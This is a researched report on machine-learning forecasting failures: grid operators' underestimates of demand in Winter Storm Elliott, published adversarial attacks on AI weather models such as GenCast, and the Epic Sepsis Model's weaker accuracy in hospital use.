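During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, several of the largest US grid operators underestimated peak demand by 5 to 9 per cent, with no attacker involved. These errors were nearly as large as those in the simulated attack on Swiss forecasts. On 23 and 24 December, utilities in the Southeast had to cut off customers. Most of the shortage came from power stations that broke down or could not get fuel, so the low forecasts were only part of the cause.

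The main official account is *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and of NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability standards. The storm covered the eastern two-thirds of the United States. In Charleston, West Virginia, the temperature fell by 42°F (23°C) in six hours. Weather forecasts had predicted the cold as early as 14 December.

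### Forecast and actual demand

Many grid operators try to keep their forecast error at or below 3 per cent. The table shows how far off three of them were. The figures for Texas and the Midwest come from S&P Global (2023), and those for PJM come from its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). PJM runs the grid for more than 65 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia (PJM, 2024).

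| Grid operator | Day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | −8.0% |
| MISO (Midwest and part of the South) | 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | −5.6% |
| PJM | 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | −6.6% |
| PJM | 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | −7.2% |

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central plains, reported an error of 9 per cent. New England's operator forecast its peak accurately. Its spokesman thought this was because fewer homes there have electric heating and temperatures were closer to normal.

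FERC found that most operators in the worst-affected area significantly underestimated their peak demand. Operators there include the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies power to about 10 million people, and Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas.

PJM revised its estimate of its forecast error several times. It pays some customers to use less power in an emergency, and when it measures a forecast error it adds their cuts back to the demand it recorded. Its first estimate of the error was 10 per cent. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions*, published in April 2023, gave 8 per cent for 23 December and 9 per cent for 24 December, because customers had cut less than expected. The lower errors in the table come from the demand figures in PJM's July report.

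*Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023), a set of slides critical of PJM, lists the forecasts for two critical hours by time of issue.

| Hour forecast | Time of issue | Forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 6 p.m. | 22 December, 5.45 a.m. | 123,499 | −9.32% |
| 23 December, 6 p.m. | 22 December, 11.45 a.m. | 125,821 | −7.62% |
| 23 December, 6 p.m. | 23 December, 11.45 a.m. | 125,475 | −7.87% |
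| 23 December, 6 p.m. | 23 December, 5.45 p.m. | 130,409 | −4.25% |
| 24 December, 8 a.m. | 23 December, 5.45 a.m. | 119,745 | −8.62% |
| 24 December, 8 a.m. | 23 December, 5.45 p.m. | 120,177 | −8.29% |
| 24 December, 8 a.m. | 23 December, 11.45 p.m. | 126,155 | −3.73% |
| 24 December, 8 a.m. | 24 December, 5.45 a.m. | 129,244 | −1.37% |

At 5.45 p.m. on 23 December, PJM's demand forecast for 6 p.m. was still more than 4 per cent too low, even though PJM had raised it by almost 5,000 MW since midday. PJM had raised its forecast for the next morning by only about 430 MW since dawn, and made the large correction to it during the evening. Some power stations need 24 hours to start, so they depended on the forecast made at 5.45 a.m. on 23 December, which was 8.62 per cent too low.

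A monthly average would have hidden most of the forecast error during the storm. FERC notes that between 1 and 23 December PJM's error at the daily peak exceeded 3 per cent on only one day. If the error was 6.6 per cent on that day and averaged 1.5 per cent on the other 22, the mean absolute percentage error for the whole period would be about 1.7 per cent. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work at FERC, told S&P Global that the misses matter, rather than the mean.

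### PJM's forecasting models

PJM's forecasts came mainly from machine-learning models, which its staff then adjusted. In its report on the storm, PJM refers only to an "algorithm" and a "suite of models". In a presentation ten months after the storm, PJM (2023) was more specific, calling the hourly forecast one of its first uses of machine learning. It listed eight models:

- four neural networks, including one designed for sudden changes in the weather
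- two programs that look for past days with similar weather
- two blends of other forecasts

A PJM staff member said in *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, an article for the public, that the similar-day program often did best on holidays.

PJM's demand forecast starts with hourly weather forecasts from three companies for 28 weather stations. PJM averages them, giving more weight to the companies that have recently been more accurate. Each model then forecasts demand, and PJM takes a weighted average of the results. Staff look at the models' recent errors and known biases, recommend changes, and agree on the final figure with the dispatchers who run the grid. The published errors are for this final figure, so they do not show which model did worst or how much of the error came from people.

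### Why the forecasts were too low

The models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which PJM says included no cold as severe as Elliott's. The temperature also fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours in some places, breaking the PJM region's previous record of 22°F, set in 2014. Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016, so the training data did not include that either.

The three-year window also excluded some useful cases. Sotkiewicz lists PJM's ten highest winter peaks, all from before mid-2019. The fourth highest, 138,109 MW on 31 January 2019, missed the window by a few months. He argues that PJM should have paid less attention to the calendar and more to the weather. His example is 30 January 2014, a similarly cold day, when demand reached 136,437 MW. By his figures, demand on 23 December 2022 peaked at 136,199 MW.

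The comparison with 30 January 2014 is easier to pick in hindsight, and that day was an ordinary working Thursday, but it shows that PJM's region had seen demand this high in similar cold. A longer training window would have included such days, but also more data from before the spread of rooftop solar panels and data centres, which change how demand responds to the weather. PJM could instead have kept the short window for its everyday models and checked them against older cold spells whenever extreme weather was coming.

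The error came more from inputs outside the range of the training data than from a change in how people respond to cold. PJM checked whether a shift to electric heating had raised winter demand and found no significant shift in its region. Errors in the weather forecasts probably do not explain most of the miss either. In PJM's chart of weekday demand for the year to July 2022, a change of 1°F moves demand by at most about 1,300 MW, except in the hottest weather. An error of 9,000 MW would therefore require a temperature forecast about 7°F too warm across the whole region, and PJM does not list such an error among the main causes. Weather forecasts were a bigger problem in Texas, where a senior ERCOT official said the cold arrived faster and was more severe than the national weather models had predicted.

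Other operators also lacked comparable data. MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those expected on 23 December. SPP had too little data on extreme wind chill, and thought its models might have lowered their demand forecasts because of predicted snow and ice that never came.

PJM's staff reduced the forecast error for 23 December and probably increased it for 24 December. On 22 December they raised the next day's forecast peak from 124,600 to 127,000 MW, which was still too low. When demand was below the forecast on the morning of 23 December, they concluded that people were using less power because of the holiday and would continue to do so on Christmas Eve. But the severe cold had not yet arrived, and demand rose all day. Their final forecast for 24 December was about 2,300 MW below their preliminary one of 124,000 MW, and its error was 7.2 per cent instead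 of the 5.4 per cent it would have been without the change.

PJM's forecasters had some reason to expect low demand. Their past holiday forecasts had tended to be too high, and they had recently changed their methods to correct for this. The correction was presumably sensible for an ordinary Christmas, but in this storm it lowered a forecast that was already too low.

### How much the forecast error added

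PJM expected to have far more spare capacity than the operator in the Swiss simulation. At the start of 23 December, it expected about 158,000 MW to be available for a peak of 127,000 MW, a margin of 31,000 MW. By about 6 p.m., unplanned outages had risen by 21,000 MW, from 12,000 to 33,000 MW. The peak was also 9,000 MW higher than forecast. The additional outages and demand together used up 30,000 MW of the margin, before counting the power PJM was sending to its neighbours.

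The following morning was worse, with about 47,000 MW of generation unavailable, an outage rate that PJM puts at 24 per cent. PJM had expected from recent experience that 5 to 10 per cent might fail in bitter cold. Ten per cent would have been about 20,000 MW, so the outages exceeded the top of that range by about 27,000 MW, nearly three times the 9,400 MW error in the demand forecast.

By this count, the forecast error accounted for between a quarter and a third of the lost margin. But a correct forecast would only have led PJM to start more power stations. It would not have lowered demand, so the harm from the error depends on how many more stations PJM would have started.

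PJM's low forecast probably left few power stations unscheduled. In PJM's day-ahead market, utilities bid for the power they expect to need, and PJM's own forecast plays no part. For 23 December, this market committed 133,000 MW of generation, more than the peak that PJM forecast. PJM uses its forecast later, when it decides whether to order more power stations to run. According to PJM, about 3,000 MW of slow-starting generation was not scheduled, which a low forecast can cause.

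If 24 per cent of that generation had also failed, PJM would have gained about 2,300 MW, roughly what it got on 24 December by paying customers to use less power. The gain might have been smaller, because power stations that had stood idle were less reliable. Of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5 per cent had an unplanned outage during it.

A higher forecast might also have prevented some of the outages. FERC found that many gas-fired stations had not arranged their fuel in advance and could no longer buy any by the time grid operators called on them. Sotkiewicz suspects that "most if not all" of the outages blamed on a lack of fuel were really failures of coordination between the gas and electricity industries. PJM denies any direct link between the load forecast and the generators' poor performance.

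PJM is surely right about frozen and broken equipment, which caused more of the outages than fuel did. Gas supply problems accounted for just over 11,000 MW of outages at the peak on 24 December, and some of the affected stations might have found fuel with earlier notice. But gas was scarce for everyone, because producers in the Appalachian region lost about 10 billion cubic feet a day, compared with the usual 2 to 3 billion in cold weather. Power stations that bought gas earlier would have left less for others.

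### Power cuts in the Southeast

PJM narrowly avoided load shedding, but utilities further south had to cut power to some customers. According to FERC, these cuts totaled more than 5,400 MW, counting those made at different times, and were the largest controlled load shedding ever recorded on the eastern grid. At the worst moment, unplanned failures had put 90,500 MW of generation across that grid out of action.

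TVA had lost nearly 6,000 MW of generation by 8 a.m. on 23 December, almost 20 per cent of its peak demand. It ordered cuts of more than 1,500 MW at 10.31 a.m. and cuts of more than 3,000 MW early the next morning. TVA uses a ten-day demand forecast to decide how much power to buy for the next day, so a forecast that is too low can lead it to buy too little (TVA, 2023). A forecast 9 per cent too low, like SPP's, would have underestimated TVA's demand by about 3,000 MW, half of what it lost when its generators failed. Buying more power at short notice was also difficult because its neighbours were short of power too.

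The forecast may have mattered more at Duke, whose two utilities had lost about 2,000 MW of generation by 8 a.m. on 24 December, a much smaller loss than TVA's. Together with two utilities in South Carolina, they had to shed more than 2,000 MW of load. Duke told its regulator that the cuts affected roughly 500,000 customers, about 15 per cent of the total.

In Kentucky, part of the shortage came from the loss of imports from PJM. On the afternoon of 23 December, two linked utilities, Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, were importing 400 MW from PJM to make up for their own failing generators. PJM cut off this supply at 4.29 p.m., as its outages and demand were rising. TVA replaced the supply for a while but then needed the power itself. Just before 6 p.m. the utilities began to shed more than 300 MW of load, affecting 54,637 customers.

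The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributed these blackouts to the utilities' own generation losses and to the loss of outside help. The utilities had lost about 900 MW to low gas pressure alone, far more than the load they shed. If a better forecast had given PJM another 2,300 MW, PJM might have been able to keep sending the 400 MW. This is the clearest way PJM's forecast error could have led to people losing power, but nobody has shown that PJM would have used the extra generation to keep sending that power.

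### The $1.8 billion in charges

After the storm, PJM imposed about $1.8 billion in charges on suppliers that delivered too little power. PJM pays power stations in advance for promising to be available, and they owe a charge for each missing megawatt if they fall short during an emergency. The total therefore does not measure the cost of the forecast error. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023) reports that suppliers who fell short delivered on average 27 per cent of what PJM expected from them. Generators accounted for 99.8 per cent of the shortfall.

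The charges applied to 277 five-minute periods, or about 23 hours. By Sotkiewicz's figures, a power station that delivered nothing throughout owed about $60,000 to $72,000 per megawatt, depending on its location. PJM uses the money to reward suppliers that delivered more than they had promised, so the charges move money between companies and do not measure the harm to customers.

PJM does not use the size of the forecast error to calculate the charges. The error could have affected them indirectly, because charges build up only while certain PJM emergency measures are in force, and PJM might have ended those measures sooner with more generation running. In July 2023 PJM and its members were still negotiating a settlement over the charges, so the $1.8 billion PJM initially charged may differ from what generators finally paid.

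### Reliance on one forecasting supplier

Many grid operators buy forecasting software from the same company, Itron. According to S&P Global, they use it to forecast about 65 per cent of peak demand across the nine North American grid operators. S&P Global gives no source for the figure, which may come from Itron.

On 6 December 2022, about two weeks before the storm, ERCOT began using an upgrade of Itron's software. In the days before the cold arrived, ERCOT staff found that the new forecasts were too low because they counted the effect of the holidays twice. ERCOT used other forecasts during the storm. Itron denies that its software was at fault and says that ERCOT had not had time to test the upgrade thoroughly.

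ERCOT's backup forecasting system came from General Electric and could use weather forecasts from only one provider. Calvin Opheim, one of ERCOT's forecasters, later said that it produced larger errors than the Itron models would have if they had been working. ERCOT needed the backup in the most difficult week of the winter, and after the storm it planned to look for another supplier of backup forecasts.

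Operators that share a supplier can still get different forecasts, because each operator's models learn from its own region's data. SPP used software from General Electric and another supplier, Enverus, together with its own system, and still had an error of 9 per cent. The low forecasts across the country therefore had more to do with a shortage of comparable past weather than with a shared supplier. The danger from a shared supplier is that a faulty update could reach several operators at once. ERCOT noticed the double counting in time, but an operator with no second forecast for comparison might have missed it.

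### Planning for forecast errors

SPP had one of the largest forecast errors but shed only 29 MW of load, for a short time, because of a local problem. It had planned for the possibility that its forecasts would be badly wrong. An SPP team sorts past errors in demand forecasts, wind forecasts and generator availability by weather conditions, then estimates how likely these errors are to happen together in each hour of the coming week. Using this method, SPP ordered slow-starting power stations to run from 22 December. It also committed several thousand megawatts of mostly gas-fired generation early, partly to give plant operators time to buy fuel.

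SPP may also have been lucky, since its outages came at a different time from those further east. But its experience supports FERC's recommendation that operators allow for uncertainty in demand and fuel supply, and consider starting power stations several days before severe cold. FERC also asked operators to improve their forecasts for extreme cold. Some of them had underestimated demand in four of the five most recent severe cold spells.

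PJM agreed in 2023 to review how it forecasts demand in extreme weather. It had underestimated demand in Elliott, but overestimated it in the next comparable test, Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026. Demand during Fern reached some of the highest peaks in PJM's history, but RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page reports that PJM had expected even more and that its errors were relatively high. In November 2025, its error for hourly peaks had been only 1.17 per cent.

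Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, calculated that PJM's day-ahead forecasts for the last week of January had a mean absolute percentage error of 3.89 per cent, compared with 1.83 per cent for its own. Enverus chose the week and was advertising its product, so the comparison is weak evidence that its model is better in general. PJM's forecasts were too high, which is less harmful than forecasting too low. PJM may have favoured high forecasts after underestimating demand in 2022, or its models may simply have been wrong.

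## Manipulated satellite data in AI weather forecasts

The grid operators in the two previous cases based their demand forecasts on weather forecasts from other organisations. Weather services now produce some of those forecasts with machine-learning models. In experiments, researchers have made small changes to such models' input data that caused them to forecast false storms or miss real ones. This input manipulation happens earlier than in the Swiss simulation, where the attacker altered a finished weather forecast on its way to the grid operator.

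### From observations to a forecast

A traditional weather model uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which takes a supercomputer. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. Both usually start from a grid covering the Earth, with values such as temperature, wind and humidity at every point. FourCastNet, an early AI model, uses a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, or just over a million.

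Google's GenCast takes the two latest states of the grid, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one:

X(t+1) = f(X(t), X(t−1), z)

Here X is the grid and z is random noise, which the model gradually refines into a forecast. The model then uses that forecast as the latest state to predict the next one. Because the noise differs each time, repeated runs produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely weather.

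Real observations rarely fall exactly on the grid points. They come from ground stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and above all satellites, which supply about 90 per cent of the data. Weather centres merge them into a grid by data assimilation. They start with a short forecast made from earlier data, called the background, and correct it towards the new observations. For a single temperature, the correction is

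a = b + k(o − b), with k = σb² / (σb² + σo²)

where b is the background, o is the observation, a is the merged value, and σb and σo are the typical errors of the background and the observation. Suppose the background is 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a satellite indicates 12°C with a typical error of 2°C. Then k is 0.2 and the merged value is 10.4°C. An attacker who lowered the satellite's figure by 1°C would lower the merged value by only 0.2°C. If four equally reliable satellites observed the same point, falsifying one of them by 1°C would move the result by about 0.13°C.

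A small error in the starting weather grid can still become a large error in the forecast, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If an error doubled every day, 0.05°C would become 1.6°C after five days. Errors also grow in physics-based models, since small differences grow in the real atmosphere. An AI model may add further errors by responding to patterns that have no physical effect.

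### The GenCast experiment

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck attacked GenCast, which they considered the leading AI weather model at the time. Their attacker wants to produce a specific false forecast for a chosen region. He has a complete copy of the model and can make small changes to the merged grid. He works backwards from the forecast he wants to find the changes that would produce it.

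According to the abstract, these changes amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. But nearly a hundred weather satellites supply about 90 per cent of the data, so an average satellite supplies just under 1 per cent, well above 0.1 per cent. In the experiments, Imgrund and colleagues instead measured the changes by how much they increased the noise in the data, in steps up to 0.25 per cent. Their mathematical limit is closer to changing every measurement very slightly than to changing one in a thousand by a large amount. The changes to each variable must average zero and have a very small spread, but they can be anywhere on Earth.

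The attacks aimed to produce false forecasts of wind, heat and rain at many places and dates. Imgrund and colleagues report how far the attack moved the forecast on average but not how often it succeeded, so the results do not give the probability that an attempt would create a false hurricane. They conclude that changes of 0.1 per cent are enough to create false extreme events and set off early-warning systems. They also hid a real disaster by altering the data for Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005, so that GenCast predicted a track that missed the city.

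Statistical checks of the input detected fewer than 3.1 per cent of the altered observations, even under conditions that were theoretically ideal for detection. This is strong evidence against relying on such checks alone. But the test does not account for forecasters, who might notice that one model predicts a hurricane and another does not.

Such small changes can have a large effect partly because the attacker can change so many numbers. Suppose the forecast wind at one place depends on d input values, and the list g gives its sensitivity to each. Independent random errors of typical size s mostly cancel out, and together they shift the forecast by about s‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the overall size of the sensitivities. An attacker who chooses the sign and relative size of every change can shift it by s√d‖g‖ with changes of the same typical size. With a million inputs, √d is 1,000, so chosen changes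 a thousandth the size of the random errors have about the same effect. The real advantage is smaller because errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar. The formula also holds only while the changes and their effects are small.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, found a similar weakness in FourCastNet. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather at 120 hours. This worked when they put no limits on their changes, but they concede that a meteorologist could easily have noticed the attack. They then restricted the changes to temperature, or to South America, and required them to be smooth and physically realistic. The forecast in the target area still changed substantially.

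They contrast this with FourCastNet's earlier tests on random noise, in which the average of many forecasts stayed close to the original. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the average would hardly move if the noise pushed some forecasts up and others down, even by a lot.

### From one satellite to the whole grid

An attacker could realistically know the model fully, since developers publish most leading AI weather models. The assumption that the attacker controls the merged grid of weather data is much harder to justify. Imgrund and colleagues claim in a poster that "a single satellite can reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast", but they tested changes to the merged grid, not to a satellite's signal.

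An attacker who controlled a satellite would still have to get the changes through data assimilation. Many weather satellites measure radiation, from which the assimilation system estimates temperature, humidity and, less directly, wind. The system also gives weight to data from other satellites and to the background. The attacker would need to know how a false radiation reading changes the grid as well as how the grid changes the forecast. An attack on the computers that store the finished grid would avoid this problem but require a break-in at the weather centre or somewhere between the centre and the model.

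Another difficulty is that the attacker must choose the changes before knowing the two states that GenCast will use. Imgrund and colleagues propose calculating the changes from a forecast of those states, based on the previous two states. The changes would then fit a slightly different atmosphere from the real one, which could weaken their effect.

The false forecast would also have to last. Weather centres start new forecasts several times a day from new observations, so a storm created by one set of false data may disappear from the next forecast. An attacker who wanted to keep a city from evacuating would probably have to alter the data repeatedly, and each change would increase the risk of discovery.

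Known incidents have been cruder. In September 2014, a cyberattack compromised four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), according to Arif and colleagues. It temporarily disrupted the agency's satellite images but did not falsify measurements. In the suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026, no neighbouring station recorded the sudden warming, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Comparing nearby stations should catch a jump of 4°C at a single station, but it would be much less useful against tiny changes spread over the whole grid.

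### AI and physics-based models in operation

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, and NOAA both run AI models in their daily operations, but neither relies on them alone.

| Organisation | System | In operation since | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single | February 2025 | One AI forecast at a time |
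| ECMWF | AIFS ENS | July 2025 | An ensemble of 51 AI forecasts |
| NOAA | AIGFS | December 2025 | One AI forecast at a time |
| NOAA | AIGEFS | December 2025 | An ensemble of AI forecasts |
| NOAA | HGEFS | December 2025 | A combined ensemble of AI and physics-based forecasts |

ECMWF (2025) introduced an AI ensemble to run alongside its physics-based system. It is up to 20 per cent better on some measures, such as surface temperature, but has a coarser grid. In May 2026, ECMWF (2026) upgraded both its AI systems to version 2, on the same day as it upgraded the physics-based system. The new AI versions also forecast waves and snow cover. At the same time, ECMWF stopped running several experimental models developed elsewhere, including FourCastNet.

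NOAA describes its AI models as guidance for forecasters. In early results, its AI ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the traditional ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). An ensemble combining the two did better than either alone. NOAA built AIGFS by adapting a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025), but that model is not GenCast. The attack's effect on GenCast is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be on the systems now in use.

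ECMWF's physics-based models may not expose every false AI forecast, because both kinds of model start from grids made by data assimilation and may share any false values in them. A physics-based forecast from the same altered grid will not contain the false storm if the attack depends on a quirk of the AI model, but both forecasts could go wrong if the attack exploits the sensitivity of the real atmosphere. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which looks for physically plausible changes that would alter rainfall, attributes adversarial attacks to quirks of the AI model. It does not test this on the altered GenCast data, which could be done by running a physics-based model from that data.

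Combining AI and physics-based forecasts in one ensemble can also hide a disagreement between them. If the ensemble had equal numbers of each, and 90 per cent of the AI forecasts but only 10 per cent of the physics-based ones showed a hurricane missing a city, the combined probability of a miss would be 50 per cent. A forecaster who saw only that figure might think the track was merely uncertain. Comparing the two groups would show that something was wrong with one of them.

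### The case for delaying deployment

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust the sources of their data. They found that attempts to detect manipulated data mostly fail, and no AI weather model yet has a mathematical guarantee that small changes to its input cannot mislead it. Many countries with conflicting interests operate the satellites, and one might falsify its own data as part of an attack on another.

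ECMWF was already running its first operational AI forecasts when the study appeared in April 2025. The study was presented at a security conference that October, and NOAA introduced its AI models two months later.

The closest thing to a reply from a weather service is *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper that the technology company Eviden wrote under a contract with ECMWF. Two ECMWF staff members reviewed it, but it is not ECMWF's official position. Mahendran et al. accept that an attacker could have full knowledge of the model, and do not rule out a state tampering with its own satellites. But they say that nobody has seen such an attack on a working system, and that one would take a lot of expertise and sustained effort. They recommend monitoring the data and testing the systems'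 security rather than delaying their use.

The usual defence against manipulated data may be a poor fit for weather forecasting. Engineers can train an image model to ignore small changes to a picture, because a few altered pixels do not turn one person into another. But a small difference in the atmosphere sometimes decides whether a storm forms, so a model trained to ignore such differences might be harder to fool but worse at forecasting storms. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that the limits ECMWF has built into AIFS keep its output physically consistent, which improves rain forecasts. These limits are not meant to protect against manipulated data, and a false storm can also be physically consistent.

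Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on physics-based models possible but too resource-intensive to be practical, because it is much harder to calculate which changes will have the desired effect than it is with AI models. This may be a little too confident, since meteorologists have long done such calculations for physics-based models, and ECMWF uses them in its data assimilation. But few outsiders have the software and computing power to do the same, so attacking physics-based models probably does take more resources.

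The demand for fully trusted data is too strict, because physics-based forecasts depend on the same satellites and no country could make all of them trustworthy on its own. The study better supports keeping the physics-based models running, since shutting them down to save money would remove the main independent check on the AI forecasts. Neither ECMWF nor NOAA has shut theirs down.

### Decisions based on the forecasts

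Manipulated data could do the most harm in hurricane forecasts. NOAA says its AI models improve forecasts of tropical storm tracks, so forecasters have good reason to take them seriously. If an attacker moved the predicted track away from a city, officials might order an evacuation too late. A false track towards a city could cause an unnecessary evacuation and make people less willing to leave next time. In both cases, forecasters would first have to believe the AI forecast, even though they also see physics-based models and satellite images of the storm.

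Airline dispatchers use wind and storm forecasts to choose routes and decide how much fuel an aircraft should carry. A false forecast could cause a detour or delay. A forecast that underestimated a headwind would be more serious because the aircraft would burn more fuel than planned, though aircraft carry reserve fuel.

Wind power is especially sensitive to forecast errors because a turbine's output rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed, until it reaches its maximum. A wind farm that produces 100 megawatts at 10 metres per second produces only about 51 at 8 metres per second. If the forecast is 10 and the actual speed is 8, the grid operator has to find 49 megawatts elsewhere. For solar farms, the main danger is a false forecast of clear sky. A false temperature could also make the demand forecast too low, as in the Swiss simulation, so one set of altered weather data could lead the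 operator to overestimate supply and underestimate demand.

An attacker might also want only to make money. Mahendran and colleagues point out that weather forecasts affect energy and commodity prices. Someone trading on a false forecast might need it to last for only a few hours, which would be easier than misleading officials throughout an evacuation.

### Accuracy when observations are missing

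Weather services can lose data without an attack, when a satellite fails, a station breaks down or a government cuts funding. Researchers measure the effect with data-denial experiments. They run the forecasting system once with all its observations and once without a chosen group of them, then compare the accuracy of the forecasts (*On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations*, 2023).

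How much accuracy a forecast loses depends on which data are missing. *OMG-HD* (2024) describes an AI model that makes local forecasts directly from observations. When its developers hid 5, 15, 30 and 50 per cent of the readings from ground stations, accuracy fell only slightly. Even with these readings missing, the model mostly did better than HRRR, NOAA's physics-based model for short-range forecasts, except on temperature and wind speed at some hours. But the model still had at least half of the station readings and its other sources of data. The test did not cover the loss of a whole type of observation.

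*FuXi Weather* (2024) describes tests that removed particular kinds of satellite data from a global AI weather system. In one set of tests, each update started from a background forecast by a system that still had all its data, which limited the damage to the current update. Another set did not use this full-data background, and removing satellite data then worsened both the gridded estimate of current weather and the later forecasts, because errors in one variable spread to others.

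Such tests are a poor guide to which satellites matter most. *FuXiWeather2* (2026), which describes a later version of the model, reports anomalous results from removing three types of satellite data. These data were often missing from the training records, so the model had probably not learned to use them properly. Filling the gaps with simulated observations made the same types appear disproportionately important, because the simulated data lacked realistic errors. A weather service that cut a satellite because of the first result might have mistaken a weakness in the model's training for a fault in the satellite.

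Missing data usually do less harm than false data. In the earlier example, losing the satellite would change the merged temperature from 10.4°C to 10°C. If an attacker changed the satellite's figure from 12°C to 8°C, the merged temperature would be 9.6°C, twice as far from 10.4°C. A weather centre also knows when a satellite has stopped reporting and can treat the forecast with more caution. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a model designed to help with this by estimating separately how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the observations and how much from the model. The model could not be expected to flag a false reading that looked normal in the same way.

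Models that forecast directly from observations could also make the GenCast attack more practical. ECMWF is researching one that would not need a separate data assimilation step. An attacker with a copy of such a model could calculate how changing one satellite's readings would alter the forecast, without first working out how the change would affect the gridded weather data.

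## Hospital risk scores that lost accuracy

Hospitals use prediction models to decide which patients need attention first, and some have been much less accurate in use than their developers claimed. As in Winter Storm Elliott, there was no attacker. The best-known example predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids reduces deaths, so a model that gave doctors a few hours' warning could save lives.

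### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital sets its own threshold for alerts, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

Epic developed its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* compares this range with the results of independent tests.

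The most influential of those tests was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model produced these results.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
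|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18 per cent of stays and found 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have found about 18 per cent of the cases. The positive predictive value was 12 per cent, or about one sepsis case for every eight flagged stays.

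Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, was imprecise. The definition greatly affects the measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another hospital study that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, at the top of Epic's range.

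The timing of a score matters even more. One of the model's inputs is whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics, and a doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis. A high score after that order is accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. They counted antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate (a sign of poor circulation) as evidence that staff had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

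| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than guessing in the last row, which comes closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. Some of the fall in accuracy is expected, because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. But a developer who included the later predictions could truthfully report an AUC of 0.87 for a model that gave doctors almost no useful warning.

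### The rise in alerts in spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it.

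| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital per day | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share from 9 to 14 per cent. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day.

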